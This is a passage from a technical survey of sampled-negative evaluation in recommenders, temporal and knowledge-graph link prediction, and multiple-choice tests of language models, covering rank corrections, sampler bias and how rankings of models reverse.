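With 100 uniform negatives, recall at 10 put about 2.2 of the 28 pairs of algorithms in the wrong order, compared with 5.1 with popular negatives. AUC is a useful control because uniform sampling leaves it unbiased, yet sampled AUC still got 1.6 pairs wrong on average. Those errors must have other causes, such as near-ties between algorithms or randomness in the draws, which probably also explain many of the errors in recall. The study's correlations are therefore weaker evidence of bias than they appear. The experiments of Krichene and Rendle and of Dallmann and colleagues are stronger evidence because both repeated the draws and found that the wrong order was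 stable.

### Language models and short lists

An evaluator can turn a language model into a recommender by listing candidates in its prompt and asking for a ranking. Short lists suit prompts better, so sampled evaluation has returned with even smaller samples. *Do Evidence-Reading Diagnostics Improve Interface Selection in Small LLM Recommenders?* (2026) scores small language models on lists of eight candidates, using films, musical instruments, short videos and music. The paper cites Krichene and Rendle and warns that its metrics measure the ranking of eight candidates, not full-catalogue retrieval.

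If the other seven candidates were uniform draws from 10,000 items, an item at position 100 would come first 93% of the time, and one at position 1,000 would come first 48% of the time. Such a test can separate good recommenders from poor ones, but it gives almost no information about which recommender fills a top 10 better.

Tests on short lists also leave out retrieval. In a working system, a program that uses less compute first retrieves some candidates from the catalogue, and the language model only reorders them. If the right item isn't among the candidates, the language model can't recommend it, whereas the sampled test always puts it on the list. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026) measured how often retrieval succeeds on Amazon product data. By its rule of thumb, even a modest NDCG at 10 of about 0.02 requires retrieval to find the right item for at least 20%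 of users. That is 2.2 times what the best retriever achieved on beauty products, from a catalogue of 1,416 items, and 5.6 times what it achieved on films, from a catalogue of 53,709. Two language models that differ clearly on eight-item lists could therefore perform almost the same in the finished product.

A more basic difficulty is that the binomial formulas assume each item's score does not depend on the other candidates, so that the sampled list is the full ranking with most items removed. A language model, however, reads the whole list at once, and *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) found that language models' rankings are sensitive to the order in which the prompt lists the candidates. Such a model may have no single full ranking for a sample to represent, in which case the corrections below, which rely on those formulas, have no clear quantity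 to estimate.

### Rescaling the rank

For recommenders that do score items separately, the simplest correction starts from the fact that the sampled position is far too good. If the hidden item comes in at position s among m negatives, then (s − 1)/m is an unbiased estimate of the share of items above it. Krichene and Rendle scale this up to the catalogue,

estimated position = 1 + (n − 1)(s − 1)/m,

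and apply the metric to the result, rounded down. The estimate of the position is unbiased. The estimate of the metric generally isn't, because top-heavy metrics are not linear in the position.

The weakness of rescaling is that it gives coarse estimates. With 99 negatives sampled from 10,000 items, the estimated position can only be 1, 102, 203 and so on. *Breaking the Top-K Barrier* (2025), a paper about training recommenders, notes that such a rescaled rank has an expected error of at least half a step, or about 50 positions here. An item scores on a top-10 metric only if it ranks above every sampled negative, and it then receives the full score. This is why recall at 10 and NDCG at 10 became identical after rescaling in the MovieLens results.

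Even so, rescaling did better than the uncorrected metric in every pairwise comparison that Krichene and Rendle made on MovieLens. They recommend it as the minimum for a sampled study, since it takes one line of code.

### Choosing a better score for each sampled position

A sampled position doesn't have to earn the score that the metric gives to a full position. The evaluator can choose any m + 1 numbers, h(1) to h(m + 1), and look for the set whose expected value comes closest to the full metric M(r) across all positions r. That is a least-squares problem. It minimizes

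Σ w(r) · (E[h(s) | r] − M(r))², summed over r from 1 to n,

where E[h(s) | r] is the average corrected score of an item at full position r. The weight w(r) is a prior, meaning the share of test cases that the evaluator expects to find at position r.

The recommenders A, B and C show what such scores can do. Consider a crude rule that gives 1 for first place in the sample, −1 for second place and 0 for anything lower. An item at position 100 comes first and second about equally often, so its scores cancel. An item at position 2 almost always comes first and keeps nearly all of its credit. For recall at 10 with 99 negatives, the expected scores are:

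| Scoring | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recall at 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Sampled, uncorrected | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.567 |
| Rescaled rank | 0.373 | 0.272 | 0.222 |
| 1 for first, −1 for second | 0.004 | 0.166 | 0.168 |

Rescaling lowers the numbers but leaves A first. The crude rule removes A's false credit and puts C first, only slightly ahead of B.

The price is noise. A single item at position 100 now scores 1 or −1 in three draws out of four, and the standard deviation of its score is 0.86, compared with 0.48 after rescaling. Least squares produces more elaborate rules of the same kind, with scores that can swing up and down from one sampled position to the next. Krichene and Rendle tried two ways of restraining it. One forbids a worse sampled position from scoring higher than a better one. The other adds a penalty for variance and minimizes

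Σ w(r) · [(E[h(s) | r] − M(r))² + γ · Var(h(s) | r)].

With γ = 0, only bias counts. With γ = 1, the rule minimizes the expected squared error for a single test case. This penalizes variance too heavily for an average over thousands of users, where most of the variance cancels out. They therefore favour values of γ below 1.

On MovieLens, every correction ranked Z first on recall, NDCG and average precision, at least when averaged over draws. Corrections with a low γ also ordered X and Y correctly. Uncorrected metrics needed more than 1,000 negatives to do that, about a third of the catalogue, while the correction with γ = 0.1 needed fewer than 60. In 100 repetitions with 100 negatives, that correction ordered each pair correctly more than 90% of the time, except Y and Z on average precision. Krichene and Rendle advise anyone who uses a correction to repeat the test with new draws, because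 correcting makes real differences harder to detect.

### What the later estimators assume

All of these rules depend on the prior over full positions. When an item beats all 100 sampled negatives, its full position could be 1 or 60, and the sample can't distinguish the two. Krichene and Rendle gave every position equal weight, which for a catalogue of about 3,700 films means expecting 2.7% of hidden films in the top 100, but X put 38% of them there.

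*Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* estimates the prior from the sampled positions, using two earlier methods by Jin and colleagues. The first, maximum likelihood, starts with a guess about the share of users whose hidden item is at each position in the full ranking. For each user, it calculates the probability of each full position given the sampled one, then averages these probabilities over all users to get a better guess. It repeats both steps until the shares settle. The second method looks for the most evenly spread set of shares that still fits the sample. The evaluator can compute any metric directly from the estimated shares or use them as the prior w(r).

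The paper also replaces γ with 1/M, where M is the number of test users, so the variance penalty shrinks as the test grows and needs no tuning. The resulting rule minimizes an upper bound on the expected squared error if the prior is right. This guarantee applies to the error in one model's score and can't extend to the order of two models, because no scoring of m sampled negatives is unbiased at every position.

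Most of the improvement seems to come from estimating the prior. One test used EASE, a linear recommender, on data from the review site Yelp, with samples of 100 items. With the uniform prior and γ = 0.01, the average error in estimated recall at cut-offs from 1 to 50 was 18.6%. Estimating the prior reduced the error to 6.1%, and replacing γ as well reduced it to 4.8%. For another model, NeuMF, the error was at least 13% with every method.

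However, an estimated prior cannot supply information that the sample lacks. A sample with m negatives yields only m + 1 frequencies, one for each sampled position, and the method uses them to estimate the share of users at each of the n positions in the full ranking. Many different sets of shares fit these frequencies equally well, even with unlimited users, and they differ most at the top of the ranking, where the metric is most sensitive. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling* calls this the "blind spot".

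Its solution is adaptive sampling, in which the evaluator doubles the sample and ranks again whenever the hidden item comes first. This stops when a negative outranks the hidden item or the sample reaches a ceiling, which was 3,200 items in the experiments. Users whose hidden item ranks badly need only a small sample, so the larger samples go to the users who determine a top-10 metric. Because sample sizes then differ between users, the fixed scoring rules no longer apply, and the evaluator has to use maximum likelihood.

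On data from Pinterest, adaptive samples averaged 260 to 310 items per user and estimated NDCG to within 2%, while fixed samples of 500 items had errors of about 2.6% to 4.3%. The authors also counted how often each method picked the true winner among five recommenders in 100 repetitions:

| Pinterest, top 10 | Fixed samples of similar average size | Adaptive samples |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 67–73 | 78 |
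| NDCG | 58–60 | 84 |
| Average precision | 52–57 | 68 |

Adaptive sampling clearly helps, but it still picks the wrong winner 16% to 32% of the time. When the leading models are close, even a small error in each score can change which one ranks first.

An alternative that needs no prior is to rank the whole catalogue, but only for a random sample of users. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* includes this as an unbiased estimator. How well it works depends on the size of the catalogue. Scoring 101 films for each of 6,040 MovieLens users takes about 610,000 scores, which would cover the full catalogue for only about 165 users. The estimate would be unbiased but very noisy. With millions of items and the same average number of scores per user, the evaluator could rank the full catalogue for hardly any users.

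### Is the full ranking the right standard?

These experiments all treat the ranking of models on the full catalogue as the correct one. Defenders of sampling question this, because the items counted as wrong answers include some that the user would have liked but never saw.

Suppose a user would enjoy 50 of 10,000 films, and the evaluator has hidden one of the 50. A perfect recommender puts all 50 at the top in no particular order, so the hidden film lands in the top 10 only 20% of the time. A second recommender that puts the hidden film at position 8, surrounded by films the user would dislike, has a recall at 10 of 1. Against 99 random negatives, both recommenders score almost exactly 1, so sampling removes the perfect recommender's undeserved penalty.

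But it removes deserved penalties just as easily. A third recommender might mix the hidden film at random with 49 films the user would hate. The hidden film would take the same positions as under the perfect recommender, so the two would get the same score on every metric, full or sampled, because the position of one film doesn't show whether the films above it were good suggestions.

Sampling can therefore correct the standard only if missing records favour some models over others in a way that the sample happens to offset. Popularity is the usual suspected cause of such bias, because people come across popular items more often and so leave more records of them. Tian (2020), in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, simulated users with known tastes and found that missing data can make a list of the most popular items appear to beat even a perfect personalized recommender.

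Cañamares and Castells (2020) made the best-developed case for sampling in *On Target Item Sampling in Offline Recommender System Evaluation*. They had systems rank lists that always included the items the user had rated in the test data, liked or not, and varied the number of unrated items from none to the full catalogue. On MovieLens 1M, the system that placed first of eight on the full catalogue fell to fifth when the lists held only rated films.

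They attributed this to how recommenders handle missing ratings. A popularity score divides the sum of an item's ratings by the number of all users, which treats every missing rating as a zero. An average rating divides the same sum by the number of people who rated the item, so it ignores missing ratings. A test full of unrated items favours methods that count missing ratings as zeros, while a test without unrated items favours methods that ignore them. More complex recommenders tend to be closer to one approach or the other.

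Cañamares and Castells used Yahoo! R3, a music dataset, to find out which order to trust. It has ratings that users chose to give, as well as 54,000 ratings of randomly assigned tracks, ten for each of 5,400 users. Since users did not choose the assigned tracks, popularity could not affect which ones were rated. The researchers ranked the systems on the ordinary ratings with different numbers of unrated tracks and compared each order with the order from the random ratings. Agreement peaked at an intermediate number of unrated tracks, which was 100 for precision@10 and recall@10 and 20 for NDCG@10.

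This result shows that a smaller list can reflect users' tastes better than the full ranking does, so agreement with the full ranking doesn't prove that a sampled evaluation is right. It supports the usual 100 negatives less strongly, because the catalogue had only 1,000 tracks. A sample of 100 was a tenth of that catalogue but would be 0.01% of a catalogue of a million, which would be a very different test. The exact peak could also easily be an accident of this dataset, since eight systems form only 28 pairs and one reversed pair moves τ by 0.07. Evaluators need random ratings to check where the peak is, but if they have them, as Cañamares and Castells point out, they can also use them directly. Cañamares and Castells suggest looking for the list size that produces few ties between systems and strong statistical significance, but a biased test can have both.

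More recent work distinguishes a sample's agreement with the full evaluation from its agreement with users' true preferences. Pereira, Said and Santos (2025), in *On the Reliability of Sampling Strategies in Offline Recommender Evaluation*, assess sampling methods on each separately. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, share the defenders' objection to Krichene and Rendle that a sample that differs from the full ranking may be more correct than the full ranking if it compensates for a bias in the data. They test this on two datasets with unusually complete feedback.

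Fifty-one active MovieLens users rated how much they wanted to watch each film in a large pool of suggestions. The researchers ranked 97 model configurations by these ratings, then ranked them again on ordinary test data, using the full catalogue, 1,000 negatives drawn uniformly or 1,000 drawn by popularity. The table shows Kendall's τ between the ranking from user ratings and each ranking from test data, when the goal is to find films that users were very interested in watching.

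| Candidates in the ordinary test | τ, top 10 | τ, top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full catalogue | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 uniform | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 by popularity | 0.28 | 0.18 |

Popularity sampling had a small advantage for short lists, in line with an earlier simulation by Ihemelandu and Ekstrand in which it seemed to reduce bias. But the 95% intervals for the three top-10 values overlap almost entirely, and the full catalogue did best for the top 100. Parajuli and colleagues conclude that their results mostly support the advice to avoid sampling, without the earlier assumption that the full ranking is correct.

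None of these correlations is high. The two models ranked highest by users' judgments never placed above 22nd in any version of the ordinary test. The second dataset, KuaiRec, records how long people watched short videos and includes 1,411 users who saw nearly all of 3,327 videos. On this dataset, the ordinary test's rankings correlated negatively with those from the complete data under every design, with τ between −0.17 and −0.59. Parajuli and colleagues suspect that this is related to treating watching time as a rating and splitting the data without regard to time, but they did not isolate the cause. For the top 10 among videos that people watched at least twice over, the best τ was −0.24 with the full catalogue and −0.19 with either uniform or popular negatives, so changing the negatives would not have made the rankings agree.

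## Link prediction and the choice of negatives

A link predictor, like a recommender, has to rank one right answer above many wrong ones. But evaluators have tried more kinds of negatives in link prediction than in recommendation, and the kind they choose can change which model should rank first.

Full ranking takes a lot of computation in large graphs. ogbl-wikikg2, a benchmark built from Wikidata, has 2.5 million entities and about 600,000 test facts. Ranking every entity for both ends of each fact requires about 3 trillion scores. The benchmark's protocol uses 500 random negatives for each end, which reduces this to about 600 million.

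For temporal graphs, which record dated interactions between sources and destinations, Poursafaei, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction*, added two kinds of negatives to the usual random ones:

- Random negatives keep the source and replace its destination with a random one.
- Historical negatives are pairs that interacted in the past but are not interacting now.
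- Inductive negatives are pairs that interacted only after the training period and are not interacting now.

They found that the order of models varied significantly with the kind of negative.

### The order that each sampler rewards

Suppose a Wikipedia editor turns next to page v with probability p(v), and the evaluator draws v as a negative with probability q(v). The model sees a shuffled list of m + 1 pages, of which one is right and m are independent draws from q. The probability that page j is the right one is proportional to

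p(vⱼ) × the product of q(vᵢ) over all the other pages on the list.

The product of q over the whole list is the same for every j, so we can divide by it, which leaves p(vⱼ)/q(vⱼ). The best possible model for this test therefore ranks pages by p/q, as Yu and Ha show, whereas the best model for the full catalogue ranks them by p.

For example, let page A be popular and page B obscure. The editor goes to A next with probability 0.30 and to B with probability 0.05. The sampler draws popular pages more often, so it draws A with probability 0.10 and B with probability 0.01. If a list contains only A and B, either A is the correct page and B is the negative (0.30 × 0.01 = 0.003), or B is the correct page and A is the negative (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005). B is the better guess by 5 to 3, although the editor is six times as likely to go to A next.

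If q is uniform, dividing p by q doesn't change the order of the pages, so a model that knows the true probabilities still gets the best possible expected score. Two imperfect models can still swap ranks because there are few negatives. If q is not uniform, even the model that knows the true probabilities can lose to another model. If the evaluator draws pages exactly as often as this editor visits them, p/q is 1 for every page and no model can do better than chance.

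Historical negatives can reverse what a model should do. On LastFM, Yu and Ha found that 81.6% of the right answers in one test were songs the listener had already played, compared with 12.2% of uniform negatives. The best model that knows only whether a listener has played a song should therefore favour songs already played. Its ideal score difference between played and unplayed songs is

log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − log(q₁/(1 − q₁)),

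where p₁ and q₁ are the two percentages. That comes to +3.46. When the evaluator drew all negatives from the listener's own history, the difference learned from the data was −8.61. In that test an unplayed song is always the right answer, so the best model favours unplayed songs.

The same division by q removes anything the right answer and its negatives have in common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Temporal Link Predictor Is Blind to Who Is Active*, apply this to the source. The probability of an interaction is the probability that the source acts, multiplied by the probability that it then picks this destination. A random negative has the same source, so the first factor cancels and predicting it doesn't improve a model's score. This doesn't matter if the task is to predict which page an editor will edit next, but it does if a bank wants to know which of its accounts will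 make a payment next.

Historical and inductive negatives can have a different source from the true link, so the source's activity can help tell them apart. Under historical negatives, a model with fewer than 20 parameters that used only how active the source had been beat two much larger neural networks, DyGFormer and TPNet, on four of five datasets. Among 13 entries on 13 datasets, TPNet had the best average rank under random negatives, 2.58, but ranked 5.08 under historical and 6.00 under inductive ones. Zhang and colleagues' full model improved from 4.27 under random negatives to 1.50 under historical and 1.54 under inductive ones.

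### An exact expected score

Yu and Ha's main experiment uses uniform negatives, so the sampler does not change the ideal order and any reversal comes from the number of negatives. They draw the negatives without replacement, so their formula differs slightly from the binomial one.

Let the right item be at position r in a catalogue of n. The number of the m negatives that stand above it, X, is i with probability C(r − 1, i) C(n − r, m − i) / C(n − 1, m), and its reciprocal rank is then 1/(i + 1). Since C(r − 1, i)/(i + 1) equals C(r, i + 1)/r, the sum over i counts the ways to choose m + 1 items from the catalogue with at least one from the top r. The expected score is therefore

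[C(n, m + 1) − C(n − r, m + 1)] / [r · C(n − 1, m)].

If the evaluator uses every negative, m = n − 1. Then C(n, n) = 1, C(n − r, n) = 0 because n − r < n, and C(n − 1, n − 1) = 1. The formula correctly gives 1/r, the full reciprocal rank.

### Six models on four graphs

Yu and Ha took the latest 32,768 interactions from each of four datasets: LastFM, Wikipedia edits, Reddit posts and MOOC, which records students' use of online course material. They trained each model on the first 85% and tested it on the rest. TGN and GraphMixer summarize the source and the destination separately and compare them only at the end. DyGFormer checks for overlap between the two histories, and a variant adds a record of the pair's past interactions. CRAFT compares each candidate with the source's recent destinations, and CRAFT-R also counts how often the pair has interacted. Each model scored every destination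 in the catalogue, and Yu and Ha used the formula to convert the positions into expected scores for 1 to 100 negatives.

Kendall's τ between the sampled and the full order was:

| Negatives | LastFM | MOOC | Reddit | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.867 | 0.733 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.867 | 0.733 | 1 | 0.867 |
| 50 | 0.867 | 1 | 1 | 0.867 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.867 |

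With 20 negatives, the order was wrong on three of the four datasets, though never for more than two of the fifteen pairs. On MOOC, DyGFormer was third in the sampled results and first in the full ones. But its full score of 0.469 was only 0.006 above CRAFT's, less than either score's standard deviation over three training runs, so the two models were close to tied in the full results.

On Wikipedia, more negatives made the order worse. One or five negatives put all six models in the right order, while 20, 50 and 100 put CRAFT-R above CRAFT. The effect of CRAFT-R's extra component, measured as its MRR minus CRAFT's, was:

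| Negatives | LastFM | MOOC | Reddit | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.0591 | −0.0001 | +0.0036 | −0.0019 |
| 20 | +0.2608 | −0.0034 | +0.0436 | +0.0037 |
| 100 | +0.2442 | −0.0057 | +0.0982 | +0.0106 |
| Full catalogue | +0.0955 | −0.0057 | +0.1718 | −0.0266 |

One would expect a change of sign in both directions if the two models' recall curves cross twice, as those of recommenders B and C do. Such changes also mean that an evaluator cannot check a sampled result by increasing the sample a little and seeing whether the order holds. On Wikipedia, the order was the same with 20 negatives and with 100, and the lead grew, but the order was still wrong.

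Researchers often justify a new component by removing it and measuring how much performance drops, so a change in its measured effect from +0.0037 to −0.0266 matters even when few models change rank. But this reversal depends on the training method. When Yu and Ha retrained both models with the loss function from the original CRAFT paper, the component helped on Wikipedia both with 20 negatives (+0.0345) and with the full catalogue (+0.0629).

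### Has this pair met before?

People return to the same pages and songs, while a random destination is usually one the source has never visited. A model can therefore rule out most uniformly sampled negatives by storing which pairs have already interacted. Poursafaei and colleagues used this idea to build EdgeBank, a baseline that involves no learning and scores a pair 1 if it is in memory and 0 if not.

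Romero, De Bie and Lijffijt (2023), in *New Perspectives on the Evaluation of Link Prediction Algorithms for Dynamic Graphs*, compared EdgeBank with a version of TGN. These are the AUC scores on Wikipedia:

| Negatives | TGN | EdgeBank |
|---|---|---|
| Random destinations | 0.972 | 0.803 |
| Historical pairs | 0.790 | 0.303 |
| Inductive pairs | 0.663 | 0.803 |

EdgeBank's scores follow from s, the share of right answers that repeat an earlier pair. If the negatives are all new pairs, EdgeBank scores a repeated right answer above the negative and ties otherwise. A tie counts as half, so its AUC is (1 + s)/2. If the negatives are all old pairs, it ties on repeats and scores other right answers below the negative, so its AUC is s/2. Both results in the table imply that s is about 0.61. On the same data, EdgeBank's AUC is therefore 0.80 or 0.30 depending only on the negatives. With inductive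 negatives, it beats a trained neural network.

Yu and Ha measured how much a modern model owes to this rule. They split right answers and negatives into pairs that had interacted before and pairs that had not, and tested CRAFT-R on each combination with 20 negatives. On LastFM its MRR was:

| Right answer | Negatives already played | Negatives never played |
|---|---|---|
| Already played | 0.404 | 0.957 |
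| Never played | 0.059 | 0.345 |

A random order would have an MRR of about 0.17, and the worst possible order 0.048. CRAFT-R is almost perfect when memory favors the right answer, but almost as bad as possible when memory favors the wrong ones. When a new song was ranked against every song the listener had never played, instead of 20 of them, CRAFT-R's MRR was only 0.0145.

This probably explains the reversal on Wikipedia. Only about two in 20 uniform negatives there are pages the editor has visited, so a test with 20 negatives mostly measures whether a model can tell visited pages from unvisited ones. When Yu and Ha ranked returning editors' next pages against only the pages each editor had already visited, CRAFT-R scored 0.820 and CRAFT 0.892. CRAFT-R was also slightly worse among unvisited pages. Its small lead in the sampled test must therefore come from separating visited pages from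 unvisited ones, while ranking against the full catalogue depends more on choosing well within each group.

Memory of past pairs is still useful under full ranking. When Yu and Ha removed the part of CRAFT-R's internal representation that separates old pairs from new ones, its full MRR on Wikipedia fell from 0.710 to 0.041. Removing a random part did not cause a similar drop. But with only a few uniform negatives, a model can get nearly the full score from this memory alone.

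### Implausible answers in knowledge graphs

In a large knowledge graph, most random negatives are the wrong type of entity. In *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?*, Douglas, Simkin and colleagues (2021) tested a baseline on ogbl-wikikg2 that ignores the head of the fact. To predict which language a person speaks, for example, it ranks candidates by how often they appear as the tail of that relation in the training data, regardless of the person. With 500 uniform negatives, it still achieved an MRR of 0.23 for predicting tails.

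Wikidata has about 250 entities that represent languages. A random sample of 500 from 2.5 million entities contains, on average, 250 × 500 / 2,500,000 = 0.05 of them, so about 95% of the time the right answer is the only language on the list. This relation is unusually common in the test and accounts for about 0.10 of the 0.23. But the problem is widespread, because only about 10% of the test items had any negative that fits the relation.

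Douglas and colleagues then drew half the negatives uniformly and half in proportion to how often each entity fills the gap. This lowered the MRR of TransE, a standard model, from 0.44 to 0.13, and that of the best model, PairRE, from 0.56 to 0.28. RotatE rose from last of five models to second. The rank correlation between the models' orders under the two samplers was about 0.6 on this graph and about 0.9 on four smaller graphs.

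The new negatives also changed how important the relations appeared to be. Replacing every relation in the graph with a single label lowered TransE's MRR by about a sixth under uniform negatives and by about half under the mixed ones. Neither figure comes from a full ranking, so the disagreement shows that at least one sampler gives the wrong order, but not which one. By the p/q rule, knowing which entities are common answers raises a model's score less under the mixed sampler than in a full ranking.

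*Are We Wasting Time?* (Cornell, Karlgren and colleagues, 2024) compared samplers with full rankings and found that uniform sampling could overstate scores by up to 40 percentage points. It proposes sampling from the entities that could plausibly fill each gap, which it identifies by counting which roles occur together in the graph. For example, anything that appears as somebody's parent is probably a person and can therefore also live somewhere. The evaluator can then draw uniformly from a list of plausible entities, or from all entities in proportion to their plausibility.

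The next table gives the average τ with the full order over 100 rounds of training. The sample was at most a tenth of all entities.

| Dataset | Uniform | In proportion to plausibility | Uniform from plausible list |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 0.718 | 0.876 | 0.909 |
| FB15k | 0.892 | 0.968 | 0.972 |
| CoDEx-S | 0.663 | 0.900 | 0.993 |
| CoDEx-L | 0.722 | 0.850 | 0.908 |

The plausible lists did best, which fits the p/q rule. Sampling within a list is uniform, so the ideal order stays the same, and a competent model would rank the excluded entities low. The lists were also short, excluding about 93% of entities on FB15k-237, so a sample of up to 10% often included every plausible candidate and came close to a full ranking. Cornell and colleagues attribute much of the poorer result for plain uniform sampling to noise between models with similar scores, so the table reflects noise as well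 as bias.

Sampling saves the most time on big graphs. On ogbl-wikikg2, sampling about 2% of entities by plausibility gave an accurate estimate of one model's MRR in about 20 seconds instead of 30 minutes. That sample still contained about 50,000 candidates, a hundred times as many as the benchmark's standard sample for each missing entity.

### Making the negatives hard

Some evaluators choose difficult negatives instead of plausible ones. Li, Shomer and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction*, studied graphs without dates or relation types, such as networks of papers that cite each other. In the usual tests, almost none of the random negative pairs shared a neighbour, so a model could reject them by counting shared neighbours. Their alternative, HeaRT, ranks each true link against 500 pairs that share one of its nodes. It selects these pairs using simple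 scores that usually indicate a link, including resource allocation, which counts shared neighbours but gives less weight to those with many links.

Under HeaRT, the best MRR on the citation graph ogbl-citation2 fell from just under 0.90 to slightly over 0.20, even though HeaRT uses half as many negatives as the original test. The ranking of methods also changed, with simpler methods taking 10 of the top-three places across the datasets, up from 5.

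HeaRT's negatives are far from uniform, so by the p/q argument it should penalize methods that resemble the scores it uses to select negatives, but the penalty seems modest. On ogbl-citation2, the MRR of resource allocation, one of these scores, fell by a factor of 4.3, compared with 3.8 for GraphSAGE, a neural network. On a graph of scientific collaborations, resource allocation came third under HeaRT.

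Low scores under such a test need careful interpretation. *TGSBM* (2026), which uses HeaRT to evaluate a new model, calls simple heuristics' MRRs of below 10% "complete failure", though its own leading score on the collaboration graph was 7.77%.

### What current benchmarks use

The Temporal Graph Benchmark, a widely used collection of test graphs, mixes full and sampled ranking. For its second version, Gastinger, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TGB 2.0*, compared the two on a graph of 47,433 Wikidata entities with dated facts. They tested EdgeBank and the Recurrency Baseline, a rule that predicts facts from how recently and how often they have occurred. The MRRs were:

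| Candidates | Recurrency Baseline | EdgeBank |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 uniform negatives | 0.734 | 0.576 |
| 1,000 negatives that fit the relation | 0.608 | 0.495 |
| All entities | 0.486 | 0.353 |

Choosing negatives that fit the relation removed about half of the inflation for the Recurrency Baseline and about a third for EdgeBank. The order of the two methods never changed, but this is weak evidence about close competitors because it comes from a single pair with a wide gap. Full ranking increased EdgeBank's running time from 104 to 2,935 seconds, but the Recurrency Baseline's only from 282 to 316.

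The benchmark uses full ranking for three of its eight graphs. For the others it draws 1,000, 100 or 20 negatives of a suitable type, with only 20 for two of the largest graphs. One of those two graphs records which apps people install from a store with about 207,000 apps. If the 20 negatives are drawn uniformly, an app the model ranks 1,000th has an expected reciprocal rank of about 0.95, compared with 1 for an app ranked first. A model could therefore leave the right app out of its top 500 every time and still get a near-perfect score.

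Elsewhere, tests with very few negatives remain common. *FOS* (2025), a temporal benchmark of links between scientific fields, draws one negative per true link by default, using random, historical and inductive sampling. With one negative per list, any ranking metric that gives more weight to the top of the list puts models in the same order as AUC. *StreamTab* (2026) uses the same three kinds of negatives and treats the choice among them as part of the task definition. Treating it this way is reasonable when the sampler imitates a real system that proposes candidates, since the model will face similar lists in use. It is harder to defend when researchers use the result to say which model predicts the next link best.

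For that purpose, Yu and Ha recommend ranking the full catalogue wherever it is fixed and the evaluator can list it. They recommend keeping historical and other special negatives for diagnosing what a model has learned. Their advice does not cover graphs that gain new nodes quickly, where the evaluator must first decide which destinations were available at each moment. For catalogues too large to score in full, they suggest retrieving candidates with a faster method and reporting how often that method misses the right answer.

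## Sampled competitors in retrieval and multiple-choice tests

A multiple-choice question tests a language model in much the same way as a few negatives test a recommender. The right answer competes with perhaps three wrong ones, and the wrong answers the examiner left out can't affect the score. Researchers who test document search take a similar shortcut when they delete most of the documents before the search begins.

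### Four options or a thousand

Suppose a model prefers a share p of all the plausible wrong answers to the right one. If the examiner draws the wrong options at random, a question with c options contains c − 1 of them, and the model passes only if it prefers none of these. The probability of that is

(1 − p)^(c − 1),

which is the expected sampled recall at 1 with c − 1 negatives. The order of two models can therefore reverse, as it can for recommenders. Let model A have p = 0.02 on every question. Let model B have p = 0 on 60% of the questions and p = 0.5 on the other 40%.

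| Wrong options | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 65% |
| 9 | 83% | 60% |
| 25 | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| 99 | 14% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 60% |

A leads until there are 26 wrong options. The order can change because neither model dominates the other.

Which model is better depends on the use. To answer an open question, a model has to rank the correct answer above every wrong answer it might give, and B does this on 60% of the questions while A never does. But A is better for a program that has to pick the best of four randomly generated candidates.

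### Exam writers don't draw options at random

Exam writers look for wrong answers that people are likely to choose. If a writer could always find the wrong answer a model is most likely to choose, that one option would make a question as hard as a thousand wrong options would, and A would score 0% and B 60% on questions with only two options. A few well-chosen competitors can therefore replace many random ones. Choosing them is difficult because different models pick different wrong answers.

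*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) supports this. It found that the pattern of wrong options a model picks gives a strong estimate of its ability, even without a record of which questions it got right. It calls a wrong option informative if models at some level of ability choose it more often than any other answer. Many recent benchmarks have more than one such option per question. Dropping an informative option would presumably help the models it attracts more than it helps the others.

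Models can also use clues in the options to pick the right answer without seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to do this. It was right 39% of the time on MMLU, which has four options per question, and 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, which has ten because its makers used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong ones. Random guessing would score 25% and 10%. A score of 41% is equivalent to guessing among 2.4 options, so the six extra options make the test hardly any harder for a model that uses such clues. The result shows that the clues exist, but not that the models people usually test rely on them.

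### Adding options

Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, did draw their wrong options at random. Their task was to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error in a list of correct sentences. They kept the same 30 faulty sentences throughout and varied the length of the list from 4 to 100, with 1,000 random lists for each faulty sentence and each length. In the "Easy" condition the correct sentences were simple ones, and in the "Full" condition they came from the whole range of difficulty. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

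| Model | Easy, 4 → 100 options | Full, 4 → 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0 → 99.0 | 98.8 → 85.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5 → 98.1 | 97.3 → 71.7 |
| A.X-4.0 | 97.7 → 95.1 | 89.0 → 56.6 |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 98.9 → 80.0 | 92.6 → 21.2 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 99.8 → 71.4 | 81.2 → 14.0 |

In the Easy condition, EXAONE fell from second place to last when the number of options rose from four to 100, and four of the ten pairs of models changed order (Kendall's τ = 0.2). In the Full condition, only HyperCLOVA and A.X swapped places (τ = 0.8). The same model ranked first every time. The test had only 30 faulty sentences, so EXAONE's two-point lead over A.X at four options could easily be due to which sentences Lee and Son chose. Its 24-point deficit at 100 options is too large to explain that way.

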